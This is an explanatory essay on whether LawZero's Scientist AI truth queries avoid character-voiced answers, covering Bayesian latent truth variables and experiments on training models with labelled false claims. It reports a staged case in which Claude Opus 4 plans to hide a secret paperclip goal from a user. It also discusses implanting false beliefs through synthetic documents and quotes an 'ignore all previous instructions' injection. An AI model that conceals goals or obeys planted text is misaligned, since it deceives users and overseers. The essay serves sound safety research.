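# Whether asking a world model "is X true?" prevents answers in an agent's voice

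## Two ways to question a predictor, and the argument for the second

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a document continues. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a document, the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A *next-token query* is a request to a model for what text is likely to follow a given text. Chatbots use these queries to write answers. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the query until the answer is complete.

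One could instead ask a network trained on the same text for the probability that a stated property of the world holds, which is called a *truth query*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposes to build AI around truth queries, and created LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to do it. The design is called Scientist AI, and the network at its centre is the Predictor. A language model can answer as one of the people, real or invented, that it has learned to imitate. One of the benefits Bengio and LawZero expect from their design is that the Predictor will not answer as anyone.

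### How a language model comes to answer as somebody

What comes next in a text depends a good deal on who is writing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this affects a network in training. One example is a story that a Claude model completed after pre-training, the stage in which a network learns only to predict. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's post. David has wanted the same post for months and gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story well requires some grasp of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Continuing a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum requires similar understanding. So the network learns to model people, just as it learns arithmetic and the rules of chess.

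Texts seldom say everything about their authors, and the network has to work from clues. A perfect predictor's output would agree with this sum:

P(next token | text) = Σ over possible authors of P(author | text) × P(next token | author, text)

The network weights each possible author by how well that author fits the text so far. A different opening changes the weights, and so changes the kind of person whose words the network produces. A chat assistant is a special case. Its developers lay out the conversation as a script with parts for the user and an "Assistant", and have the network continue the Assistant's part. Then, in post-training, they adjust the network until this character is helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think this adjustment refines the character but leaves the mechanism largely unchanged.

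In *character takeover*, the aims of a character that the model is simulating come to govern the model's output. For example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with a line in which the assistant reminds itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued the reasoning by giving the goal as making paperclips and planning how to keep the conversation off the subject. It then gave the user a friendly answer that didn't mention paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged this goal. Making paperclips is a stock goal for rogue machines in writing about AI, and the model had produced a goal that suited the sort of character the opening line implied.

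The researchers staged the scene, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens unprompted, but it does show how it can happen. One line was enough to change who was speaking, and the answer the user saw then served that speaker's aim of concealment. A character has more opportunity to influence longer outputs, because the model infers who is speaking from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced.

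Asking for a better character, such as an honest expert, may not solve the problem. Bengio said in an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that one can request a different persona, but "at the end of the day you get what a person would say", and people deceive for all kinds of reasons.

### Asking whether a statement is true

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a minimal example of a truth query. The input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model also assigns probabilities to that sentence, but they measure how likely the words are to follow one another in a document. A widely repeated falsehood can therefore score higher than a truth that nobody would bother to write down.

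Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They write the Predictor's answer as Q(y | x), where y is the statement in question and x is whatever the questioner takes as given. The statement y must be true or false, which rules out "Hello!" They also rule out "Red is the best color" because they treat it as expressing a preference, though a statement that a certain person prefers red would pass. Every admissible statement names a yes-or-no variable. The data directly show the values of some of these variables, such as the output of a program that somebody has run, but most are unobserved, including nearly everything one would want to ask about. A *latent truth variable* is an unobserved variable of this kind. It stands for whether a claim is true, and one infers its value from what it helps to explain.

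The inference goes by Bayes' rule. It begins with a *prior*, the probabilities that hypotheses about the world have before any data come in; Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Updating the prior on the data gives the *posterior*. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D),

so that a hypothesis gains when it made the data likely and loses when it did not. The posterior probability of a statement is then an average of what the hypotheses imply about it, in which each counts according to its own posterior probability.

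A toy example with invented numbers shows how the two queries differ. The owner of a well sells the water and has put up a notice. Suppose the prior probability that the water is safe is 0.5, and the notice would read "This water is safe" with probability 0.9 if the water is safe and, because the owner wants to sell it, 0.6 if it is not. Otherwise the notice would end with another word, such as "cold". Given only the first three words, a next-token query should return "safe" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Given the whole notice, a truth query about whether the water is safe should return 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. The 0.75 is a forecast of what the owner writes, whereas the 0.6 is the probability that the water is safe, with the owner's interest in selling it already taken into account.

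Nobody can carry out this calculation over every hypothesis that language can express, so the Predictor is a network trained to approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest in the narrow sense that they depend on the prior, the range of hypotheses and the data, and not on the effects of giving them. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

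### The argument

Bengio and LawZero make the case against characters in several places and in varying words. Its steps are these.

1. A truth query returns a probability and not an utterance.
2. The variable that the query asks about belongs to the world and to no speaker.
3. Training rewards the Predictor for explaining what people said, not for reproducing it.
4. So no character is there to answer.

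In the paperclip case, the character had several paragraphs in which to make a plan and carry it out. A single probability between 0 and 1 leaves no room for that, and the Predictor keeps no memory between queries that could preserve a plan. But the network must output the probability directly as a quantity. If someone asks a chatbot for a probability and it types "0.05", those digits are text, and a character may have produced them just as it may produce any other words.

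The whole system also uses prose. A second component, the Explainer, can write statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor then assigns them probabilities and averages over the results. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes generate misleading or self-serving arguments, but they think this does not matter as long as a neutral estimator judges those arguments. Premise 1 therefore covers only the estimator's number, not what the Explainer writes.

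Premise 2 is about the question, not the form of the answer. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI put online, Bengio (2025) describes two ways to word a query to the Predictor. Using "somebody would say X" gives "the same thing as an LLM" (large language model). Using "it is true that X" reveals "what the AI really thinks, rather than what a human would say". ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned about the world when its training data contain mostly what people say.

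The yes-or-no form is therefore not enough protection by itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could in principle recover a language model's next-token probabilities from truth queries alone, by asking for each token how probable it is that the text continues with that token. Such a query is about a speaker, so its answer will reflect the speaker's habits and aims. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues gives a more direct example, in which a user asks what, factually, an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. They would bar questions about the behaviour of agents from a public version of the system. Premise 2 is thus partly a rule for the people who write the queries.

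A harder condition, which no rule for users can meet, is that "It is true that X" must keep its plain meaning inside the network. LawZero reserves a *factual syntax* for measurements, executed computations, proofs and hypotheses about the world, but on politics or psychology the data consist almost entirely of what people have said. If the factual form came to mean something like "well-informed people say that X", every truth query on those subjects would become a query about speakers, possibly without anyone noticing. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named this drift of meaning. He has arguments that it should not happen but could not completely rule it out.

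The main argument is that the same claim appears in many records, including paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and sometimes next to a measurement. A nonstandard meaning that fit some of these records would generally fit the rest badly. This is encouraging but not a guarantee, because what well-informed people say also fits a great many records. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption and propose to test it, for example with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask for the fact or for what someone said.

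Premise 3 is the reason to expect the network to keep the two apart. Next-token training rewards matching the text, whatever the text is. The Predictor instead learns from records of who said what, which LawZero calls *communication acts*, and has to explain each recorded claim using a latent variable for whether the claim itself is true. Bengio's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the claim that the Earth is flat. However many people assert it, their assertions are better explained as coming from a group with a false belief, because that explanation fits everything else in the data about the planet. He said the training makes the system reason about "why did people say those things rather than imitate what people would do". LawZero concludes that the Predictor has "no incentive to imitate undesirable forms of text".

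Explaining speech is closer to reproducing it than this contrast suggests. A good explanation of what people say makes their actual words probable, so a Predictor that explains well must contain good models of speakers, including liars. LawZero also writes that the Predictor "never learns to imitate" deceptive patterns in human writing. If that means the Predictor can't imitate them, it is wrong, because one form of query gets the same answers a language model would give. The premise can support the weaker claim that the models of speakers are parts of an explanation, and that a separate variable represents whether the claim is true.

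Bengio and colleagues also expect that variable to explain much of what people report, because a single fact about a chemical compound can account for reports by many people in many settings, while a hypothesis that consists only of reports has to account for each one separately. Human science does seem to work this way. But they present this expectation as a premise that experiments should test, and Bengio sounds somewhat more confident than that in the talk and the interview.

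If all three premises hold, a truth query about rain or well water needs no speaker, unlike a next-token query, whose answer is by definition somebody's next words. The conclusion follows in that sense, but it concerns only characters. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model's network might have aims of its own, apart from any character. LawZero addresses that worry with a separate requirement that training must never depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers.

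### Voice, opinion and influence

"No character is there to answer" can mean more than one thing, because an answer can be in an agent's voice in three senses. I will use the owner of the well as the example for all three.

The most obvious is *voice*, which is text spoken in character. Someone asks about the water, and the system replies that it is perfectly safe and that the family has drunk it for years. *Opinion* is an answer that matches what a character would say. For example, the system returns only the number 0.99, but that is the number the owner would have given. *Influence* is an answer shifted by what an agent did or wants. The 0.6 in the worked example is an influenced answer. It would have been 0.5 if the owner had not put up the notice, and higher than 0.6 if the owner had had nothing to sell.

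Premise 1 bears only on voice. A number contains no persuasive language, but it can still exactly match a character's opinion. To rule out a character's opinion, the argument has to rely on the other two premises, that the variable belongs to the world and that training rewards explanation, and so on their assumptions about meaning and explanation.

None of the premises rules out influence by agents, nor should they, because a system that no agent's conduct could affect would learn nothing from testimony. Bengio and colleagues keep the author, venue and date of each communication act so that the Predictor can give reliable sources more weight. In the toy case, suppose the notice was written by a careful inspector, who would write "safe" with probability 0.9 if the water is safe and only 0.1 if it is not. The same words now raise the probability that the water is safe to 0.9. The answer therefore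 depends heavily on who wrote the notice and why, which the Predictor has to infer like anything else.

"The owner wrote it to sell water" is a modest example of an *agent-containing hypothesis*, an explanation of the data in which an agent with its own aims produced or selected some of that data. The posterior will include many such hypotheses, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some may describe malicious agents.

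The *relocation objection* is that truth queries only move an agent's effect from the output text to the posterior. Hypotheses that contain an agent can still change the probability that the statement is true, or the probability that a particular source wrote the evidence for it.

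## A false claim recorded with its source

The relocation objection is weakest when a false claim comes with its author's name and other evidence bears directly on the claim. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's website, where the FAQ page stated in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²".

The claim is meant to replace gravity as an explanation. A floor accelerating upward at that rate would press against people's feet just as the ground does under gravity, so dropping a ball can't refute the claim. But falling objects accelerate at about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, which refutes it, because a rigid disc rising at a single rate would give the same reading everywhere.

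Although the network learned from the society's page, a truth query should return a probability near zero for the society's claim about the ground. A next-token query about the page should still return the society's own words.

### From a web page to a record

*Contextualization* rewrites raw text so that every record is marked as either a communication act or a factual observation. The society's sentence becomes a communication act, with its source, venue and date attached. That record is true as long as the page contained the sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not.

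The rewriting matters because the dataset in the formal model is a list of true statements, and updating on a statement by Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 1. If someone entered the society's sentence as a bare statement, the Predictor would have to treat the acceleration as certain and explain the readings at the poles some other way, and no further evidence could correct the mistake.

Ordinary pre-training doesn't make claims certain in this way, but repeating a claim has a similar effect. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on it would repeat the claim, and each additional copy would make the error harder to fix. With contextualized data, they argue, each copy would only teach the network more about the people who make the claim. Experiments would need to test whether networks use the context this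 way.

It is also not entirely clear which sentences should count as factual. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines only measurements, computations and proofs as factual, but its example of a factual record is "The Earth orbits the Sun", a theory that a great many measurements support. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor need not accept the current consensus. LawZero counts the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as factual.

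A Predictor that is certain about the Earth's orbit will do no harm, but anyone who enters a theory as a fact fixes its probability at 1, and the Predictor will then return that person's opinion whatever the rest of the data imply. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that a rough early version could use language models to compile the verified facts, keeping to things that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio answered the suggestion as a whole with "that's exactly the plan". But agreement is evidence about what people believe, so a list compiled this way would treat common opinion as a measurement, which contextualization is supposed to prevent. The strict definition avoids this but leaves far fewer factual records to learn from.

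Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. They expect records to be misfiled occasionally, and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

### A variable for the claim itself

The Predictor now has to explain the page's contents. The Explainer proposes a small set of unobserved statements that might help account for the record, and it can also propose how those statements depend on one another. For the society's page, it might propose that its writers sincerely believe the Earth is flat, or that members repeat one another's arguments out of loyalty to the group.

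Statements like these could explain the page without addressing whether the ground is accelerating. Bengio and colleagues therefore add Requirement 4.6, under which the Explainer must include the truth of a claim among the proposed statements whenever a record reports that claim. So "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" gets its own latent truth variable, in factual syntax, and the Predictor has to give it a probability.

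The rule applies only to claims that can be true or false, and someone has to decide which claims those are. Bengio and colleagues would record "torture is wrong" as something a certain person said, and philosophers of any view can accept that record. They do not promise convergence on moral truth, if moral truth exists.

Including the latent variable lets training influence it. A network learns by *gradients*, which measure how a small change in each of its settings would alter its training score. Because the probability of the claim helps determine the probability of the record, evidence about the record can change the probability of the claim. A network trained only to make the observed statements likely, with no latent variables, would get no such signal.

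Bengio and colleagues leave the exact training score open, but require that only the posterior minimises it. A standard measure of the distance between two probabilities has this property. If q is the Predictor's present answer and p is the posterior probability, the measure is

J(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and its slope is

ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

Training lowers q when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative, until q equals p. By Bayes' rule, the log odds ln(p/(1 − p)) equal the prior log odds plus a term for each independent piece of evidence. Each term is the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

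### The numbers

Call the society's claim X and give it a prior probability of 0.5, which is generous. Suppose the society asserts X with probability 0.9 whether or not X is true. Suppose also that someone compares gravity at the equator and at the poles, and that the readings differ with probability 0.99 if X is false and 0.01 if X is true. They differ, which favours not-X by 99 to 1. Then

P(the society says X) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9

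P(X | assertion, readings) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.01.

The 0.9 cancels out of the second calculation, and it would still cancel if the society had repeated X a thousand times. The readings also don't change the probability that the society's website asserts X, which is still 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.9. The Predictor can therefore be nearly sure both that X is false and that the society will keep asserting it.

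The slope shows where the 0.01 comes from. The society's assertion contributes ln(0.9/0.9), which is zero, so the record of the false claim has no effect on the variable for that claim. The readings contribute ln(1/99), or about −4.6. At q = 0.5 the slope is therefore 4.6, and training lowers the answer until it reaches 0.01. Requirement 4.6 ensures that the variable takes part in training, but its final value depends on the prior and the other evidence. Without the readings, the answer would stay at 0.5, because contextualization keeps the claim from counting as a fact but does not refute it.

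The calculation assumed that the society is indifferent to the truth, which helped. A real Predictor would have to learn this. Suppose it starts with even odds that the society is either indifferent, as before, or careful, asserting X with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false. After the assertion alone, the probability of X is 0.64. After the readings, it is 0.018, and the probability that the society is indifferent has risen from its initial 0.5 to 0.89.

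This is a small version of Fornasiere and colleagues' flooded internet, except that here a measurement does the sharpening. The Predictor has learned about the society's reliability as well as about the ground. If the society next makes a claim on a subject that nobody has measured, again with a prior of 0.5, that claim raises the probability only to 0.525. Before the readings came in, it would have raised the probability to 0.59. The society's assertion about X still influenced the final answer, moving it from 0.01 to 0.018, but that change is too small to worry about.

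To get this answer, the questioner submits the claim in factual syntax without mentioning the society. The Predictor can respond directly or first use the Explainer again, which might produce a statement about gravity at the poles. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's statements to a proof sketch, which can make a mathematician more confident of a theorem than a first impression would. The system can also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

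Text that a user types with the question should go through the same rewriting. If the user writes "I believe the Earth is flat", the Predictor receives the fact that someone said so, and LawZero expects that this will not lead it to agree. An instruction to ignore all previous instructions becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect some resistance to planted text, but acknowledge that an attack on the contextualization software itself could still succeed.

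### Whether facts will do the explaining

In the toy case, somebody chose the variables and the numbers. A real Predictor considers many hypotheses, and the most probable ones might describe only who says what. Bengio and colleagues assume instead that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give a central explanatory role to facts other than communication acts (Assumption 4.10, *factual latent dominance*).

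One argument for it is that people's beliefs generally come from the state of the world, and what they say comes from their beliefs, so a model that includes these earlier causes should better predict what they say. Even psychologists and social scientists explain what people say by hypothesising things nobody has said.

Another argument is that factual variables can shorten the total description of the data. Suppose the prior halves for each extra bit in a hypothesis's description, and stating some fact takes 30 bits. If the fact holds, each of a hundred people reports it with probability 0.9. Without any shared cause, each would report it with probability 0.5. When all hundred report it, including the fact improves the fit by 100 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 85 bits, which is well over the 30 needed to state it. With only five reports the gain is about 4 bits, and the hypothesis without the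 fact is favored. Factual variables should therefore be favored on subjects that many people discuss and less so on obscure ones. But another shared cause, such as a press release that all hundred people had copied, would improve the fit as much as a fact they had all observed.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that facts constrain one another. The Earth's shape affects eclipses, time zones and flight routes, so data on any of these bear on the others. Communication acts constrain one another much less. One person can say that the Earth is flat and another that it is round, and the records that they said so will both be true.

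These are good reasons to expect that the Predictor will need facts, but they don't establish which ones. The truth of X explains nothing about the society's page, since the society would have written the same thing either way. The useful facts are what the society's members believe and why they go on believing it. Assumption 4.10 counts these as factual variables, because a belief is a property of the world and not a communication act. The assumption can therefore hold perfectly even when people's beliefs and aims provide most of the explanation, so it doesn't guarantee that hypotheses containing agents will be rare or weak. Those hypotheses are harmless here because the measurement is independent of the society.

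### Whether the words will keep their meaning

The calculation also assumed that the variable labelled X stands for X. Assumption 4.11, *adequate natural language semantics*, is that with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor will have what Bengio and colleagues call semantic coverage. This means it won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data warrant it. If a statement remains ambiguous, the ambiguity should show up as uncertainty in the answer.

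Coverage is a weaker condition than understanding. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the intended reading of the society's sentence, and 0.1 to the reading "the society says that the Earth is accelerating upward". Its answer should then be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, about ten times the correct 0.01. If it is evenly split between the readings, the answer is 0.455. Coverage holds in both cases. An uncertain answer may be acceptable when it makes a system more cautious, but 0.455 would serve someone who wants to know about the Earth badly.

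Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by noting that language models already handle meaning well, and they expect the Predictor to do at least as well from the same text. They concede that skill with language does not guarantee that a factual variable matches the meaning of its words. Their main argument that it will is that a single meaning has to fit a wide variety of records. They also argue that, because the same words name the truth variable and appear inside the recorded claims, the simplest thing for the network to learn is one shared meaning for both.

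They discuss one objection at some length. The data contain many records in factual syntax about mathematics and physics but almost none about most other subjects, so it is unclear why syntax that the network has seen mainly with measurements and proofs should work for questions about history or people's motives.

The reply begins with Requirement 4.6. Every claim anyone makes about history introduces a truth variable in factual syntax, so the network is trained on that form in all subjects, even where nobody has observed a fact directly. Medical studies, replicated measurements and formal proofs supply direct examples, and the way language builds sentences from familiar parts should help carry the meaning over to new subjects. Scientific theories can then compete as hypotheses according to how well they fit direct observations.

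Practice does not guarantee that a model will correct false claims, however. Suppose the data on some question consist entirely of testimony. In one model the claim is true and most of the sources are accurate. In another the claim is false, but the same sources assert it just as often because they are mistaken. Both models can give every record the same probability, and then the records cannot show which is right. The choice has to depend on something else, such as the prior or how accurate the same sources are on subjects where measurements exist. A newspaper that reports rainfall accurately is probably not systematically wrong about who won the election. This is sensible reasoning, and historians do something like it, but it helps much less with people's private motives, where hardly any source has a track record that can be checked.

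Bengio and colleagues call both assumptions modelling and engineering premises, and do not claim to have proved them. They make their later claims conditional on these premises and recommend testing them in any system that someone builds. For factual latent dominance, one could check whether the Explainer's proposals actually use facts as explanations. For the assumption about meaning, one could check whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether they respect contradiction and entailment. The most relevant test would use factual syntax for kinds of statement that the network had seen mostly as things people said. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

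These tests need a Predictor. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two cheaper alternatives to training a very large system from scratch: training small models, and continuing to train an existing language model on contextualized data. The second would lose the mathematical guarantees. It would also be an imperfect test of whether factual syntax acquires the right meaning, because the model would already have learned from huge quantities of unmarked text.

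### Questions about what someone will say

The expectation that the Predictor will match a language model's skill with words depends on the claim that truth queries can recover next-token probabilities if the Predictor approximates its target well (Claim 4.9). The reason is that contextualization adds labels to the text without removing anything, so a network that can account for all the records must be able to predict the wording of documents.

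The society's sentence begins "The Earth is constantly accelerating", and one possible next word is "upward". The statement that the page continues with some text beginning with "upward" is an enormous "or" over every continuation that starts with that word, but it is still either true or false, so the Predictor can give it a probability. The same works for every other token. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a requirement for an implementation, and have not verified that current training methods meet it.

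A short program could continue from there, adding one token at a time as a chatbot's software does, until it had written a new page for the Flat Earth Society. The page would be in the society's voice, even though the Predictor had returned only numbers. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but each query includes the text written so far, so the character persists. Premise 1, that a truth query returns a probability and not an utterance, therefore holds for each query but not for the system as a whole. Together, the program and the Predictor form a language model, which is capable of character takeover.

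Better training should not remove this ability, because the Predictor needs its models of speakers to explain what they say. The design therefore still allows queries about characters, and the wording of each query determines whether it is about them or something else.

Factual syntax does not automatically separate claims about the world from claims about speakers. "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that the Earth is flat" is in factual syntax, but it is about speakers. Many everyday statements are also about speakers, though less obviously. Whether a drug is approved depends on what a regulator has declared, and whether a theory is the leading one depends on what scientists say about it. Fornasiere and colleagues would keep questions about the behaviour of agents out of a public version, but a filter would need a rule for which questions count. A strict rule would exclude much of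 history and psychology, which Bengio lists among the subjects that people will want to ask about.

Wording matters just as much in the part of the query that the questioner takes as given. In the toy case, before anyone has compared gravity at the equator and at the poles, the Predictor should give a probability of 0.5 that the readings will agree. If the questioner takes X as given, it should answer 0.99, as would a consistent member of the society. The Predictor is not speaking as a character, and 0.99 is the correct answer to that question. It matches the society's opinion because the questioner supplied the society's premise as a fact. Bengio and colleagues would require newly imported documents to be contextualized before they enter a query. The premise would then be "the society says X", and the answer would return to 0.5.

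## Models trained on claims marked as false or unreliable

The calculations about the Flat Earth Society assumed that a network uses the mark on a record. Several groups have tested a similar assumption on ordinary language models by adding claims to the training text, marking them as false, doubtful or factual, and then questioning the model.

None of these models is a Predictor. They learned by next-token prediction, with no latent truth variable for each claim, and most had already learned from a huge amount of unmarked text. Bengio and colleagues would not start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, but they say experiments that do could still provide evidence about their approach.

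### Documents labelled as false

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that assume a false claim is true, then train another model further on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from the conceivable (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

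Training without warning labels usually led the models to treat the false claims as true. They used the claims when they wrote code or made estimates, and mostly kept to them when a second model argued against them, though the absurd claims held up less well. Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim when it behaves this way and shows internal signs that resemble those of genuine knowledge.

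They then put a warning at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models believe a falsehood. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, describing the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the warning and classified the documents as false.

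Forty thousand documents with warnings should not make a claim more probable, just as assertions from a Flat Earth Society indifferent to the truth should not. A credible warning should make the claim less probable. For plausible claims, the model answered much as it would have without the warnings. In LawZero's terms, it treated the contents of communication acts as facts.

The training method helps to explain this. Llama was trained to predict the words of the documents, which it could do equally well by learning that Roman concrete absorbs methane or by learning that documents with this warning contain that claim. Little else in the fine-tuning data depended on the difference. Under Requirement 4.6 the difference would matter, because the Predictor has to give the claim itself a probability that fits the other records. This requires other records that bear on the claim, such as a chemical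 analysis of the concrete. The warnings on Llama's documents helped most where the model had already learned a great deal that contradicted the claim.

The model did not absorb the claims when the researchers replaced the documents with chats and opened each chat with an instruction that stated the claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. A similar instruction at the top of a document worked only partly. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training on the chats changed a role-playing part of the network but not the part that produces truthful answers.

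If so, a language model can keep a claim separate from the facts by assigning the claim to a character. LawZero wants the same separation without the character. The chats show that a network can store a claim without the claim affecting its other answers, but they included an explicit instruction to play a part, whereas a communication act only records who said what.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody in particular, and this had no clear effect on how well the model absorbed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced the model's belief somewhat, but that changed more than how authoritative the text seemed.

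This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to add source labels to an existing model at a late stage. It is weaker evidence about the Predictor, which would be trained on text from the same sources across many subjects and could learn which ones tend to be right. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source supported the false claim, so the source did not help the model predict anything else.

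### Learning which sources to trust

In an older experiment, a claim's source did help predict the rest of the training data. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless alias. For example, a question might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen". Separate examples defined the aliases, for instance by linking xyz to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

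In a second stage, the model received only definitions, for new aliases. All of these were correct, so they differed only in their tags. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nobody had told it what the tags meant. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because the first stage changed how much the model learned from examples in the second.

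This supports an important part of LawZero's argument. An initially meaningless mark acquired meaning because statements carrying it helped to predict other records. The effect also appeared, weakly, in a small network trained from scratch on a numerical version of the task, so it does not require pre-training on ordinary text.

But the separation was far from complete. In the first stage, the model absorbed even the unreliable definitions to some extent, which slightly worsened its answers. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a brand-new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, a result they could not explain. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, definitions with the reliable tag again worked better.

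Another variation resembles a mistake in contextualization. The researchers made the tags right for only 95% of the people, so some definitions with the reliable tag conflicted with the answers in the data, and some with the unreliable tag agreed with them. The model absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag *more* than the true definitions with the unreliable one. A tag that is nearly always right can therefore outweigh evidence that it is wrong in a particular case. The danger is greater for the Predictor, which cannot revise a factual record. As such errors become rarer, the Predictor will rely more on the factual form, so each remaining error can do more harm.

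Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage of training. Questions about who an alias stood for showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements, but questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where the person had lived, showed no such advantage. So even a plain negation only partly affected what the model learned.

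Slocum and colleagues had this work in mind when they varied the credibility of their documents, but did not find the effect. The two results are compatible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used two tags that perfectly predicted whether a definition would be useful, while ordinary documents contain thousands of weak clues about reliability. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, notes that pre-training mixes documents from all kinds of sources without metadata, so a model has to tell them apart mainly by superficial features of style. It suggests *conditional pretraining*, which means supplying information about each document during training, as a possible remedy. LawZero's source labels would do this from the start.

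However, supplying the source can help a network without teaching it which sources are reliable. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models learned from web pages paired with their addresses, and replacing each address with a meaningless code worked just as well. The addresses may help simply by showing which documents belong together. So if a Predictor trained with source labels scored better on general benchmarks, that would be little evidence that it had learned which sources to trust.

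### A tag for facts

Unlike a warning or a source label, factual syntax is meant to mark a statement as true, whatever its subject, when the statement appears as an observation or as a premise in a query. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to treat a "facts" tag in the prompt this way. They wanted a single model that would accept any claim a researcher placed in the tag, so that researchers could test how it behaves under false beliefs without training a new model each time.

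The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas and, for each claim, kept 200 to 500 documents that assumed it was true. Each training example had a claim inside the tag followed by one of its documents, and the model was trained to predict only the document. The researchers then put new false claims in the tag and asked questions whose answers depended on them. They counted an answer as a success only if it agreed with the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cited the tag or the prompt.

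On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 9% of the time. The success rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in claims added about 10 percentage points.

This is the best evidence here for LawZero's hope that a phrasing can acquire a general meaning that applies to new claims. The training needed many different claims rather than many repetitions of a few, which suits a Predictor trained on records on many subjects. However, the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and success rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

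The experiment also shows how easily a model can learn the wrong meaning for a tag. Sutradhar and Roger added some true claims to the training data so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. A network could also learn a false association for factual syntax, because it mostly sees that syntax in physics and mathematics.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B often handled tagged claims much as LawZero would want a communication act handled. When it went along with a claim, it almost always attributed it to the prompt. It did so less after training on the documents, and less still after further training that rewarded it for leaving out the attribution. The new beliefs were also weaker than those of models trained on one claim at a time. When users challenged an answer or asked a question that presupposed the truth, the model gave up the false claim more often.

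Sutradhar and Roger looked inside the network for words such as "false" and "wrong" and found weaker signs of them even when a false statement appeared in the prompt without the tag. Learning to accept claims in one form seems to have made the model somewhat less sceptical of claims in general. LawZero would train on both forms from the beginning, which may prevent this, but testing only whether the Predictor accepts factual records would not reveal the problem.

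### False answers that follow a rule

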